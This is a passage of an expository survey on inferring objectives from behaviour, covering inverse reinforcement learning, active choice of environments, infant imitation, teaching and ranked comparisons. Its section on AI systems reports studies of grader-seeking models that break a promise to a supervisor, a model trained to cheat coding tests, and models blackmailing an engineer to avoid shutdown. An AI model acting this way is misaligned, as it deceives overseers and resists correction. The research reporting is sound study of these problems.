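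| How often the second switch fails | Prefers state 2: switches out of state 1 | Likes its usual actions: switches out of state 1 | Angle between the environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 50% | 90% | 42° |
| Half the time | 88.0% | 90% | 2.7° |
| One time in 10 | 89.8% | 90% | 0.3° |
| One time in 100 | 89.98% | 90% | 0.03° |

If the switch never works, a few dozen observed choices are enough to tell the two teachers apart. If it fails once in a hundred tries, the learner would need over two million choices in state 1 just to bring the standard error down to the size of the difference, even if it already knew the first policy exactly. Cao and colleagues point out that their condition amounts to solving a system of linear equations, and they warn that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward when that system is badly conditioned. A large ratio between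 the system's largest and second-smallest singular values indicates this problem (the smallest is always zero, because of the constant).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built an example in which such errors can lead a learner to infer the opposite of the true reward. Their teacher earns 1 in one of two states and nothing in the other. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes, so it acts at random. In the second, one action in one state shifts the transition probabilities by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero. But the exact *negative* of the true reward explains the teacher's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $\beta$. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a learner that optimises this negated reward loses about 4.8 as measured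 by the true reward, compared with the 10 that staying in the rewarded state forever is worth.

They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Think of the changes that each environment hides as a flat surface in the space of all rewards. The constant lies in both surfaces, so the first angle between them is always zero. The second principal angle, $\theta_2$, is the smallest one left after setting the constant aside, and it is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. Their theorem says that if both teachers are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the recovered reward, then an agent that optimises this reward under *any* dynamics loses at most

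$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are the constants from their theorem about a single teacher, and the same assumptions apply.

A two-dimensional drawing shows where the sine comes from. Each teacher's behaviour confines the recovered reward to a narrow strip around a different line through the true reward, so the recovered reward must lie where the two strips cross. That region is a small square if the strips cross at a right angle, but if they are nearly parallel it is a long, thin diamond whose far tips lie a long way from the true reward. The factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ grows about two-million-fold between the first and last rows of the table.

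Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used their own windy grid, with a north wind for one teacher and an east wind for another. Stronger winds widened the angle, and the recovered reward then came closer to the true one and transferred better to a south wind. The guarantee is too loose for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. With Shannon entropy it contains a factor of $\exp(2R/(\tau(1-\gamma)))$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\tau$ the weight on entropy. For $R=\tau=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this factor is nearly 500 million. The theorem covers the worst case, and nobody has yet shown how much of this factor is necessary.

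### Choosing where to watch

A learner should choose the environments when it can, since so much depends on how they differ. Amin and Singh worked out what a learner can infer about the reward when the teacher is optimal, the reward depends only on the state, and the learner can impose any dynamics.

Their procedure starts with a knockout tournament. The learner pairs up the states, and in each state the teacher can stay or move to the other state in the pair, which shows which one it prefers. One environment covers all the pairs in a round, so the learner needs about $\log_2 d$ environments to find the best of $d$ states, and as many again to find the worst. Then, in each remaining state $s$, the teacher chooses between staying forever and a lottery that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha_s$ and to the best one otherwise. If the teacher takes the lottery, the learner raises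 $\alpha_s$ in the next environment, and if it declines, the learner lowers $\alpha_s$. The value of $\alpha_s$ at which the teacher switches between the two options determines the reward of $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner runs this search for all the states at once, so with 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the whole procedure takes about 20 environments.

This settles the case of the three rooms, where the teacher always walked to room 3 and the learner could not rank the other two. Suppose room 1 is the worst, and the teacher prefers staying in room 2 to a lottery between rooms 1 and 3 exactly when the chance of room 3 is below 40%. Then room 2 is worth 0.4 on a scale where room 1 is worth 0 and room 3 is worth 1. The reward is still known only up to scale and an added constant, and the procedure comes with no guarantee for a teacher who is indifferent to everything.

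Few experimenters can build an environment where a coin toss sends the teacher to the best state in the world, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that must choose from a given list of environments. Their greedy rule picks the environment that is guaranteed to remove the largest volume of candidate rewards, whatever the teacher does. The rule needs at most $n\ln(V/\epsilon)$ environments to come within $\epsilon$ of what the best possible strategy guarantees with $n$, where $V$ is an upper bound on the starting volume. They tested it on grids of 100 squares, with one square worth 10 and five others worth 1, which the learner could change only by adding walls. For comparison, they fitted rewards to one maze at a time, using 100 different mazes and several settings of Ng and Russell's margin method. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some square's reward by more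 than 5.

This greedy rule assumes a teacher who never errs and whose reward depends only on the state. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their teacher is entropy-regularised, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights $\theta$. In each of $n$ rounds, the learner picks one set of dynamics $P$ from a finite list and sees $m$ recordings.

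To choose, it needs a measure of what each option would reveal. Villin and colleagues use the curvature of the teacher's optimal value as a function of the weights, a matrix $\mathcal{H}_P(\theta)$. If the curvature in some direction is large, a small change to the weights in that direction changes the teacher's behaviour a lot, so a few recordings pin the weights down. If it is zero, the change is invisible under $P$, however many recordings the learner collects. The curvatures of the environments already used add up to a total $\mathcal{H}_k$ after $k$ rounds, and the information gain from $P$ is

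$$g_k(P)=\big\|\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\,\mathcal{H}_P\,\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\big\|,$$

with a generalised inverse where $\mathcal{H}_k$ has zeros. This is large when $P$ reveals a lot about something on which the learner has little evidence so far. The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't have, so it first goes round all the environments in turn until its estimate is good enough. Then it switches to whichever environment has the largest estimated gain.

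After this warm-up, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks in proportion to $1/(nm)$, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as the batches aren't too large. This rate doesn't depend on the number of listed environments. If the learner keeps taking turns instead, its bound grows with that number, because it keeps returning to environments that add no new information. For dynamics that are *not* on the list, there is a second term that more recordings don't reduce, which comes from reward changes that none of the listed environments can reveal.

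In tests on 100 random mazes with three goals, a learner that chose environments by information gain from the start needed 20 recordings to do as well as the turn-taking learner did with 100. The version with a warm-up, which the theorem covers, took about 60 recordings to catch up with the version without one. So the method that needed only a fifth as many recordings as turn-taking has no guarantee. How much choosing helps also depends on the list of environments. When Villin and colleagues generated ten environments that all revealed the same thing, choosing among them didn't help, and plain imitation did about as well as inferring a reward. Choosing helped most when some environments were similar and others differed from the rest.

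As with the broken switch, but on a larger scale, the learner often chose mazes that nobody could solve. When every goal is walled off and plenty of floor is open, the teacher wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach.

Villin and colleagues assume that the learner knows the features, the dynamics and the teacher's temperature, which is the weight on entropy. If the assumed temperature is wrong, their bounds include an extra error proportional to how far the teacher falls short of the optimum under the assumed model. Adding environments would not by itself reveal the temperature, because doubling both the reward and the weight on entropy leaves behaviour the same in all of them. The experiments cover only small environments that a computer can solve exactly.

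### An AI system as the teacher

The same difficulty arises when the observed agent is an AI model. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's answers. Developers want the model to do what they and its users intend, but training may instead produce a model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model act alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

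Separating the two requires a situation in which the grader and the developers want different things. Describing such a situation in the prompt works badly because capable models may suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of articles, memos and transcripts that treated an invented fact as true, for instance that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The documents described what each party wanted but never how a model behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

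A single belief of this kind proves little. A model that starts writing comprehensions may be serving the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. So each experiment uses two copies of the model. One learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies,

$$\text{rate}(\text{grader wants }f,\text{ users want the opposite})-\text{rate}(\text{grader wants the opposite},\text{ users want }f),$$

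where "rate" is how often the copy's code has the feature $f$. A model that just happens to like comprehensions writes them equally often in both copies and scores zero.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The style choices were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Besides the grader and users, the parties were OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more and more as training went on, while its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

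In a second experiment, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
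|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Let $b$ be the version's general inclination to finish the task, and let $g$ and $d$ be the pull of the grader's and the leadership's wishes, respectively. If the log-odds of breaking the promise are $b+(g-d)$ in one copy and $b-(g-d)$ in the other, then $g-d$ is 0.4 for the early version and 2.1 for the late one. The experiment yields only this difference, so a model that ignores both parties and a model that cares equally about both would each score zero. A third party that nobody thought to include could also matter more than either.

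Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it put the grader slightly ahead of the users even for the model trained to please users. They attribute this to that model's training rather than to the measure, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training did shift the result towards users. That is plausible, but it makes the absolute numbers harder to trust than the changes. A better check used a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original.

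The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and a score near zero could just mean that the model did not adopt those beliefs. If the documents about the grader were more convincing than the others, that would inflate every score, but it would not easily explain why the same documents affected the late version so much more.

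This design cannot distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being retrained and so protect some other aim. Both follow the grader in every experiment. They would behave differently only where the grader had lost its power over the model and the model believed this.

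## What can teaching, comparison and explanation add?

Choosing new environments gives a learner more behaviour to watch, but other kinds of evidence can also distinguish between objectives that fit the same recording. The learner may know what limited the teacher. The teacher may act in a way meant to make the objective clear, judge which of two attempts went better, or explain a choice.

### An adult with her hands full

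In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff let 14-month-old infants watch an adult light a lamp by touching it with the forehead. A week later, 8 of 12 infants did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated the experiment in 2002, but varied whether the adult's hands were free. For some infants, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When her hands were free, 69% of infants (9 of 13) copied the head touch, but only 21% (3 of 14) did when her hands were occupied.

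Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants judge whether an action made sense in the circumstances. Bayes' rule shows why the blanket should matter. Suppose an infant starts out 10% confident that the head has some advantage over the hand. Suppose too that an adult with free hands would use her head 2% of the time if it had no advantage, and always if it had one. Seeing her use it raises the infant's confidence to

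$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times0.02}\approx 85\%.$$

An adult who is clutching a blanket can't use her hands, so she has to use her head whatever her objective is. Her action is therefore no evidence of a preference, and the infant's confidence stays at 10%. A learner that overlooked the blanket would wrongly reach 85%.

It is much less clear whether infants reason like this. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that infants copy less when a woman is wrapped in a blanket because the blanket distracts them from what her head is doing. They replicated the original difference, with 71% of infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. But when the adult had already spent five minutes playing in the blanket, kicking a ball because she couldn't throw it, 73% copied the head touch.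 Her hands were more obviously occupied than before, so infants reasoning about constraints should have copied less. Adding two red smileys as a distraction when her hands were free lowered copying to 53%, but the sample was so small that the drop could easily be chance.

Markus Paulus and colleagues suggested instead that infants may copy more readily when the adult's posture matches their own, since infants steady themselves with their hands on the table when they lean forward. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that other explanations fit those results too. Posture also can't explain the behavior of the infants who got used to the blanket, since the adult's hands were not on the table then either.

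*Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely, 2013), co-written by two of the original researchers, revises their earlier account. It admits that the first version was close to unfalsifiable, because both copying and not copying had counted as signs of rational inference. In the new experiment, whether the adult's hands were free again affected how many infants copied her (65% against 24%) when she looked at the infant and spoke to it, but made no significant difference when she addressed no one. Király and colleagues take this to mean that eye contact and speech mark an action as worth learning, even if it looks inefficient. But 13 of the 35 infants whom the adult ignored also copied the head touch, so infants don't need to be addressed to pick up an odd action.

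*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) found no effect of covering the adult's hands. Among its 63 children, 46.2% of those who saw visible hands copied the act, as did 45.9% of those who saw covered hands. The adult didn't shiver or mention being cold, so the children may not have understood why she was holding the blanket. But if covered hands alone produced the gap found in 2002, a sample of this size would very probably have shown a similar one. The blanket experiment illustrates well how context should change an inference, but it is weak evidence that infants make that inference.

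### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children copy steps that they can see are useless. In an experiment described in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014), Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a transparent box, using some actions that visibly did nothing. The chimpanzees skipped those actions, while the three- and four-year-olds copied every step. Later studies found this "over-imitation" in several cultures but not in bonobos or orangutans, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021). *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012) notes that adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do.

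Pressure from an experimenter can't fully explain why people copy useless steps. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a confederate open it while posing as a visitor. The people who watched weren't being taught and didn't know they were in an experiment, yet most of the children and most of the adults copied all the useless steps.

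People may copy useless steps because they mistake them for necessary ones, or because they take them for a rule about how the thing is done, like clinking glasses before drinking. Király and colleagues cite evidence for the second explanation from an experiment by Ben Kenward, in which preschoolers copied actions they had already discovered to be unnecessary. If there may be such a rule, copying every step is a sensible precaution. Suppose a useless step wastes one second and leaving out a required one is as bad as wasting a hundred seconds. It is then worth copying any step that has more than a 1% chance of being required. Robot builders take a similar precaution when they reward a robot for both task success and imitation.

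### Showing and doing

A teacher who wants to be understood can make the learner's job easier. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), built a model of such a teacher on top of the usual one. Somebody who is merely doing a task follows a Boltzmann-rational policy, which gives each path $j$ a probability $P_{\text{do}}(j\mid R)$ under the reward $R$. An observer who watches this person uses Bayes' rule to compute $P_{\text{obs}}(R\mid j)$. Somebody who is showing the task chooses paths by how well they would inform that observer:

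$$P_{\text{show}}(j\mid R)=\frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R\mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'}P_{\text{obs}}(R\mid j')^{\alpha}}.$$

When $\alpha=0$, the path is random. As $\alpha$ grows, the teacher becomes more likely to pick the path that leaves the observer most confident in the true reward. The same rule explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, although both sets are equally likely as random draws.

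In one experiment, Ho and colleagues had people cross a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty. The researchers told every participant which colours were safe. They asked some just to play, and told the others that somebody would watch their route and then play on a different grid. The players took efficient routes, while the demonstrators went out of their way to cross safe coloured tiles and went back over squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the players. The demonstrators lost no points by taking detours, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people would give up to teach.

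In a simpler experiment with three possible goals, people who were demonstrating their goal more often chose the route that ruled out the other goals early, even though the end of the route would have revealed the goal. They did so on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just playing.

Ho and colleagues then gave the coloured-tile routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the person is doing a task. It recovered the rewards more accurately from showing than from doing. However, they had not allowed the algorithm to give any coloured tile a positive reward. Without that limit, it might have given orange tiles a positive reward when a person circled over them.

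The opposite mistake is to assume that a demonstrator is teaching when they aren't. Suppose a learner thinks orange tiles are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Someone who is just playing crosses orange half the time if it is safe and 5% of the time if it is dangerous. Someone who is teaching, with a very large $\alpha$, always crosses orange if it is safe and never if it is dangerous.

| Route the learner sees | Chance orange is safe, if the learner assumes doing | Chance orange is safe, if the learner assumes showing |
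|---|---|---|
| Crosses orange | 91% | 100% |
| Keeps to white | 34% | 0% |

If orange is safe and the person is only playing, they still keep to white half the time. When that happens, a learner that assumes the person is teaching gives zero probability to orange being safe, and no later evidence can change that. Its mistake is to treat the person's avoidance of orange as a deliberate signal. In this example, a learner that fails to notice teaching still moves toward the right conclusion, but with less confidence.

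The observer in *Showing versus Doing* is naive because it assumes the teacher is just doing the task. Ho, Cushman and colleagues stress that demonstration depends on the teacher and learner both understanding that the teacher means to convey something. A pause or a repeated movement then carries information, but a learner may mistake a hesitation for a message if that shared understanding is missing.

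### When the best demonstration is not the best behaviour

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the teacher and the learner together. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with probabilities over the possible rewards and updates them based on what the person does. It doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own, so a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for them rather than to want coffee. Because the robot will later act on what it has learned, the person has a reason to teach it, even if that means less reward at first.

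In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so somebody working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects the person to act as if working alone infers that $\theta$ is below one half, probably well below, and makes 90 staples, worth $90\times0.51=45.9$. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, because somebody working alone would be willing to make one of each only at that value. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1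 on the robot's.

In general, if the person makes two staples and the robot then makes 90 more, the total is worth $92(1-\theta)$ to the person, while if the person makes one of each and the robot then makes 50 of each, it is worth 51. These values are equal at $\theta=41/92$, about 0.446, so by symmetry the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 0.446 and 0.554. The best demonstration can therefore differ from optimal behaviour even when the robot assumes it is watching optimal behaviour, because what the person makes matters far less than what the robot makes afterwards.

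If the robot wrongly assumes that the person is teaching, it rules out every $\theta$ from 0.446 to 0.5 after seeing two staples. This mistake does no harm here, because the robot would make 90 staples under either interpretation. In the coloured-tiles example, the same mistake would make it avoid safe tiles needlessly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid. A demonstrator who simply maximised reward went to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstrator chose a path $\tau$ to maximise

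$$\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)-\eta\,\|\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\|^2,$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the reward weights, $\phi(\tau)$ for the features along the path, and $\phi_\theta$ for the feature totals that the robot should associate with those weights. The constant $\eta$ sets how much reward the demonstrator will sacrifice to communicate. In one example this demonstrator visited both of the good areas on the map. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did better after teaching on every measure. It did best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations. If it expected pure noise it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection too many rewards predicted the same path.

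These demonstrators were programs that knew exactly how the robot would interpret their demonstrations. Human teachers have to guess how it will interpret theirs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow the optimal teaching policy, but leave open how a person and a robot might come to understand each other's policies.

### Ranked attempts

People can often judge a performance that they couldn't give. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this to learn from bad demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, takes a set of recordings ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network $r_\theta(s)$ so that better recordings get higher totals. If recording $j$ ranks above recording $i$, the network should make this probability large:

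$$P(j\text{ beats }i)=\frac{e^{\sum_{s\in j}r_\theta(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in i}r_\theta(s)}+e^{\sum_{s\in j}r_\theta(s)}}.$$

A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrations, but it gives every recording the same total, so a single pair of unequally ranked recordings rules it out. The method also doesn't require an explanation of why the demonstrations were good. It searches for whatever changes from the worse recordings to the better ones, and reinforcement learning can then increase that change further.

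Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 recordings per game from a partly trained program. The learner outscored the best demonstration in seven games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 in the racing game Enduro, where the best scored 84. In Hero it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. These tests ranked the recordings by their true game scores. When paid workers compared the recordings by eye instead, they agreed with the scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. The learner still outscored its demonstrations in five of the eight games.

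The learner sometimes scored highly without finding the right reward. In Pong, it came to prefer long games without a clear winner. In Q\*bert, its reward predicted the true scores badly, but the learner found a repeatable trick that wasn't in the demonstrations: luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

A learner that extrapolates assumes that the trend in the recordings continues beyond them, which can be wrong. Suppose a teacher reaches for a cup around a kettle that is hidden from the learner and extends 8 cm from the straight line to the cup. The teacher's reaches curve away from that line by 8, 10 and 12 cm, and the teacher ranks the straightest highest because it takes the least effort. A learner that extrapolates from this ranking reaches straight for the cup and hits the kettle. If the ranking had included one failed reach in which the hand touched the kettle, the learner would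 have avoided this.

### What comparisons identify

Skalse and colleagues analyzed what a learner could infer from unlimited comparisons. Suppose a judge compares two clips of any length and chooses between them with probabilities given by the softmax of their total rewards. If the learner knows how noisy the judge is, these comparisons determine the reward of every transition that is possible in the environment. They therefore resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping and redistribution that demonstrations leave open, except on impossible transitions.

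The robot on the slippery floor chooses only what to attempt, so its behaviour couldn't separate reward A, which gave 1 for any move to the right, from reward B, which gave −1 for going straight right and 2 for slipping diagonally. A judge can separate them by comparing what actually happened. Shown one clip of each outcome, a judge with reward A picks each equally often, while a judge with reward B picks the slip about 95% of the time if the weight on randomness is 1. The learner can then work out which way the robot should go on a dry floor.

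In the two-state world, the judge compares a clip of moving from state 1 to state 2 with a clip of staying in state 1. The judge prefers the move 90% of the time when the reward is built from $v=(0,0)$, but 0.1% of the time when it is built from $v=(0,10)$, which explains the teacher's behaviour equally well.

But this works only if the judge scores just what is in the clip, and people may well also count how promising the situation looks at the end. If the judge adds the discounted value of the final state, the second figure returns to 90%, and the comparison adds nothing to what the demonstrations showed. Clips from this world also can't show whether the judge dislikes pressing the switch or arriving in state 2, because every press in them succeeds, so someone would have to simulate a failed press.

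If the judge can compare only whole runs, some of the ambiguity returns. Shaping changes the total reward of every run from a given starting state by the same amount, so comparing those runs can't reveal it. Comparing runs that start in different states reveals any difference in potential between those states. Both kinds of comparison can still reveal redistribution, which helps with transfer because redistribution caused the harm in the earlier examples of changed dynamics.

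A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one. A perfect judge's choices reveal only how the clips rank by total reward. Knowing that somebody prefers a clean table to a small spill, and a small spill to a broken cup, doesn't settle whether to risk breaking the cup to avoid the spill. A noisy judge's error rate also reveals the size of the difference. Picking the better clip 73% of the time implies a difference of 1, and picking it 95% of the time implies a difference of 3. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. If the judge errs out of inattention, equally often on every pair, the percentages don't depend on how much better one clip is.

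### Giving reasons

The teacher can also explain. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared explanation with demonstration in a cooperative teaching game. Explanations were hurt more than demonstrations when teacher and learner perceived different things, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. The cup example suggests why. A warning about the kettle is of little use to a robot that can't detect kettles, but that robot can still avoid the kettle by copying the curve. If somebody then moves the kettle, only the explanation would let a robot that can detect it go straight.

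The most detailed recent evidence on reasons comes from language models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a problem in models made by their company, Anthropic. In fictional tests, a model working on its own had the chance to do something unethical in pursuit of its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests. The researchers trained it further on different kinds of examples:

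| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More cases with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In every example in the second row, an assistant turned down an opportunity much like those in the tests, yet the rate fell only to 15%. To get the reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues generated the answers with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training. In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so these examples never demonstrate the behaviour that the tests measure.

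A separate automated audit covered a wider range of misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on the audit. This is risky because the tests then no longer reveal a problem that remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

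In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents instead of conversations. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), and others were stories about AI systems that behave well and think through their decisions. Training on them lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related runs, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

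The drop from 15% to 3% is the best support for the view that examples alone leave the reasons open. Both sets of examples used the same kind of situation, and the assistant made the same choice in both. A model trained on bare refusals could learn either to turn down this sort of bait or not to deceive people, and the written reasoning favours the second. But the instructions that produced the reasoning may have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving a reason. The quality of the answers clearly mattered, since misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better.

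The audit supports a somewhat different conclusion, that reasons shown to a model in only one kind of story may not carry over to others. The larger set of test-like cases also contained reasoning, but it generalised less well than the advice, which was far shorter and covered different situations.

A model can also imitate a written reason, just as it can imitate other behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues checked whether their models had merely memorised the constitution, and found that models that recalled it better also blackmailed less. But their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

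## What if the teacher's rationality is unknown?

Every method described so far relies on a behavioural model, even when the learner watches the teacher in many environments. If the teacher knocks the cup onto the floor and walks away, the learner has to decide whether the teacher wanted the cup and fumbled, or wanted it on the floor. People forget things, plan badly, hold false beliefs and change their minds as temptation gets closer. Random noise describes few of these errors well. A learner that doesn't know how its teacher errs has to infer both the errors and the objective from the same recordings.

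### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for a learner that knows the environment and the teacher's whole policy $\pi$. The learner can already predict everything the teacher will do, so it gains nothing by watching longer. They call the function that turns a reward into a policy a planner. This is the behavioural model of the earlier sections, but the learner no longer knows it. A teacher is a pair $(p,R)$ of a planner and a reward, and the pair is compatible with the observed policy if $p(R)=\pi$.

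Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line: let the planner output $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all. (When the learner knew the behavioural model, the feasible set was large but still excluded most rewards.)

The two-state world shows what the compatible pairs look like. Suppose the teacher always switches out of state 1 and always stays in state 2. For any planner $p$, define the negated planner $-p$ by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$, so it does for each reward $R$ what $p$ would do for $-R$.

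| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs this policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the teacher does, 0 otherwise | Gets what it wants at every step |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the teacher does, 0 otherwise | Fails at every step |
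| Far-sighted: maximises long-run reward | 1 in state 2, 0 in state 1 | Wants to be in state 2, and goes there |
| Far-sighted, negated | −1 in state 2, 0 in state 1 | Wants to avoid state 2, and goes there |

All five pairs produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate because each one only restates the policy.

A learner that has to act on such evidence can lose a lot. Define the regret of a policy under a reward as the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy $\pi$ the learner might follow,

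$$\max_{R}\operatorname{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{\pi',R}\operatorname{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

To see why, take the reward $R$ with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and call the gap $M$. If $\pi$ falls short of the best policy by $x$ under $R$, it falls short by $M-x$ under $-R$, because reversing the signs swaps the best and worst policies. The two losses add up to $M$, so at least one is $M/2$ or more. In the two-state world with $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1 for each action, totals run from −10 to 10, so every policy has a worst-case loss of at least 10 out of a possible 20. Copying the teacher loses the full 20 if the reward is −1 for the teacher's usual action and 1 for the other one.

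### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. That preference might also rule out explanations that seem contrived here, such as the teacher hating everything it does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Their argument has two steps.

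First, adding one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for $\pi$. The pair's program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Second, a few short instructions turn a program for $\pi$ into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, they define a reward of 1 for the action $\pi$ takes and 0 for any other, and a planner that searches for the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as a compatible pair can be.

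Suppose the shortest program for $\pi$ takes a million bits and each of these additions takes 100. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate ones take little more than a million. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. A sensible explanation that took 1,001,000 bits would therefore start out roughly $2^{900}$ times less probable than a degenerate one, and no observation of behaviour could change that ratio, because both predict the same behaviour.

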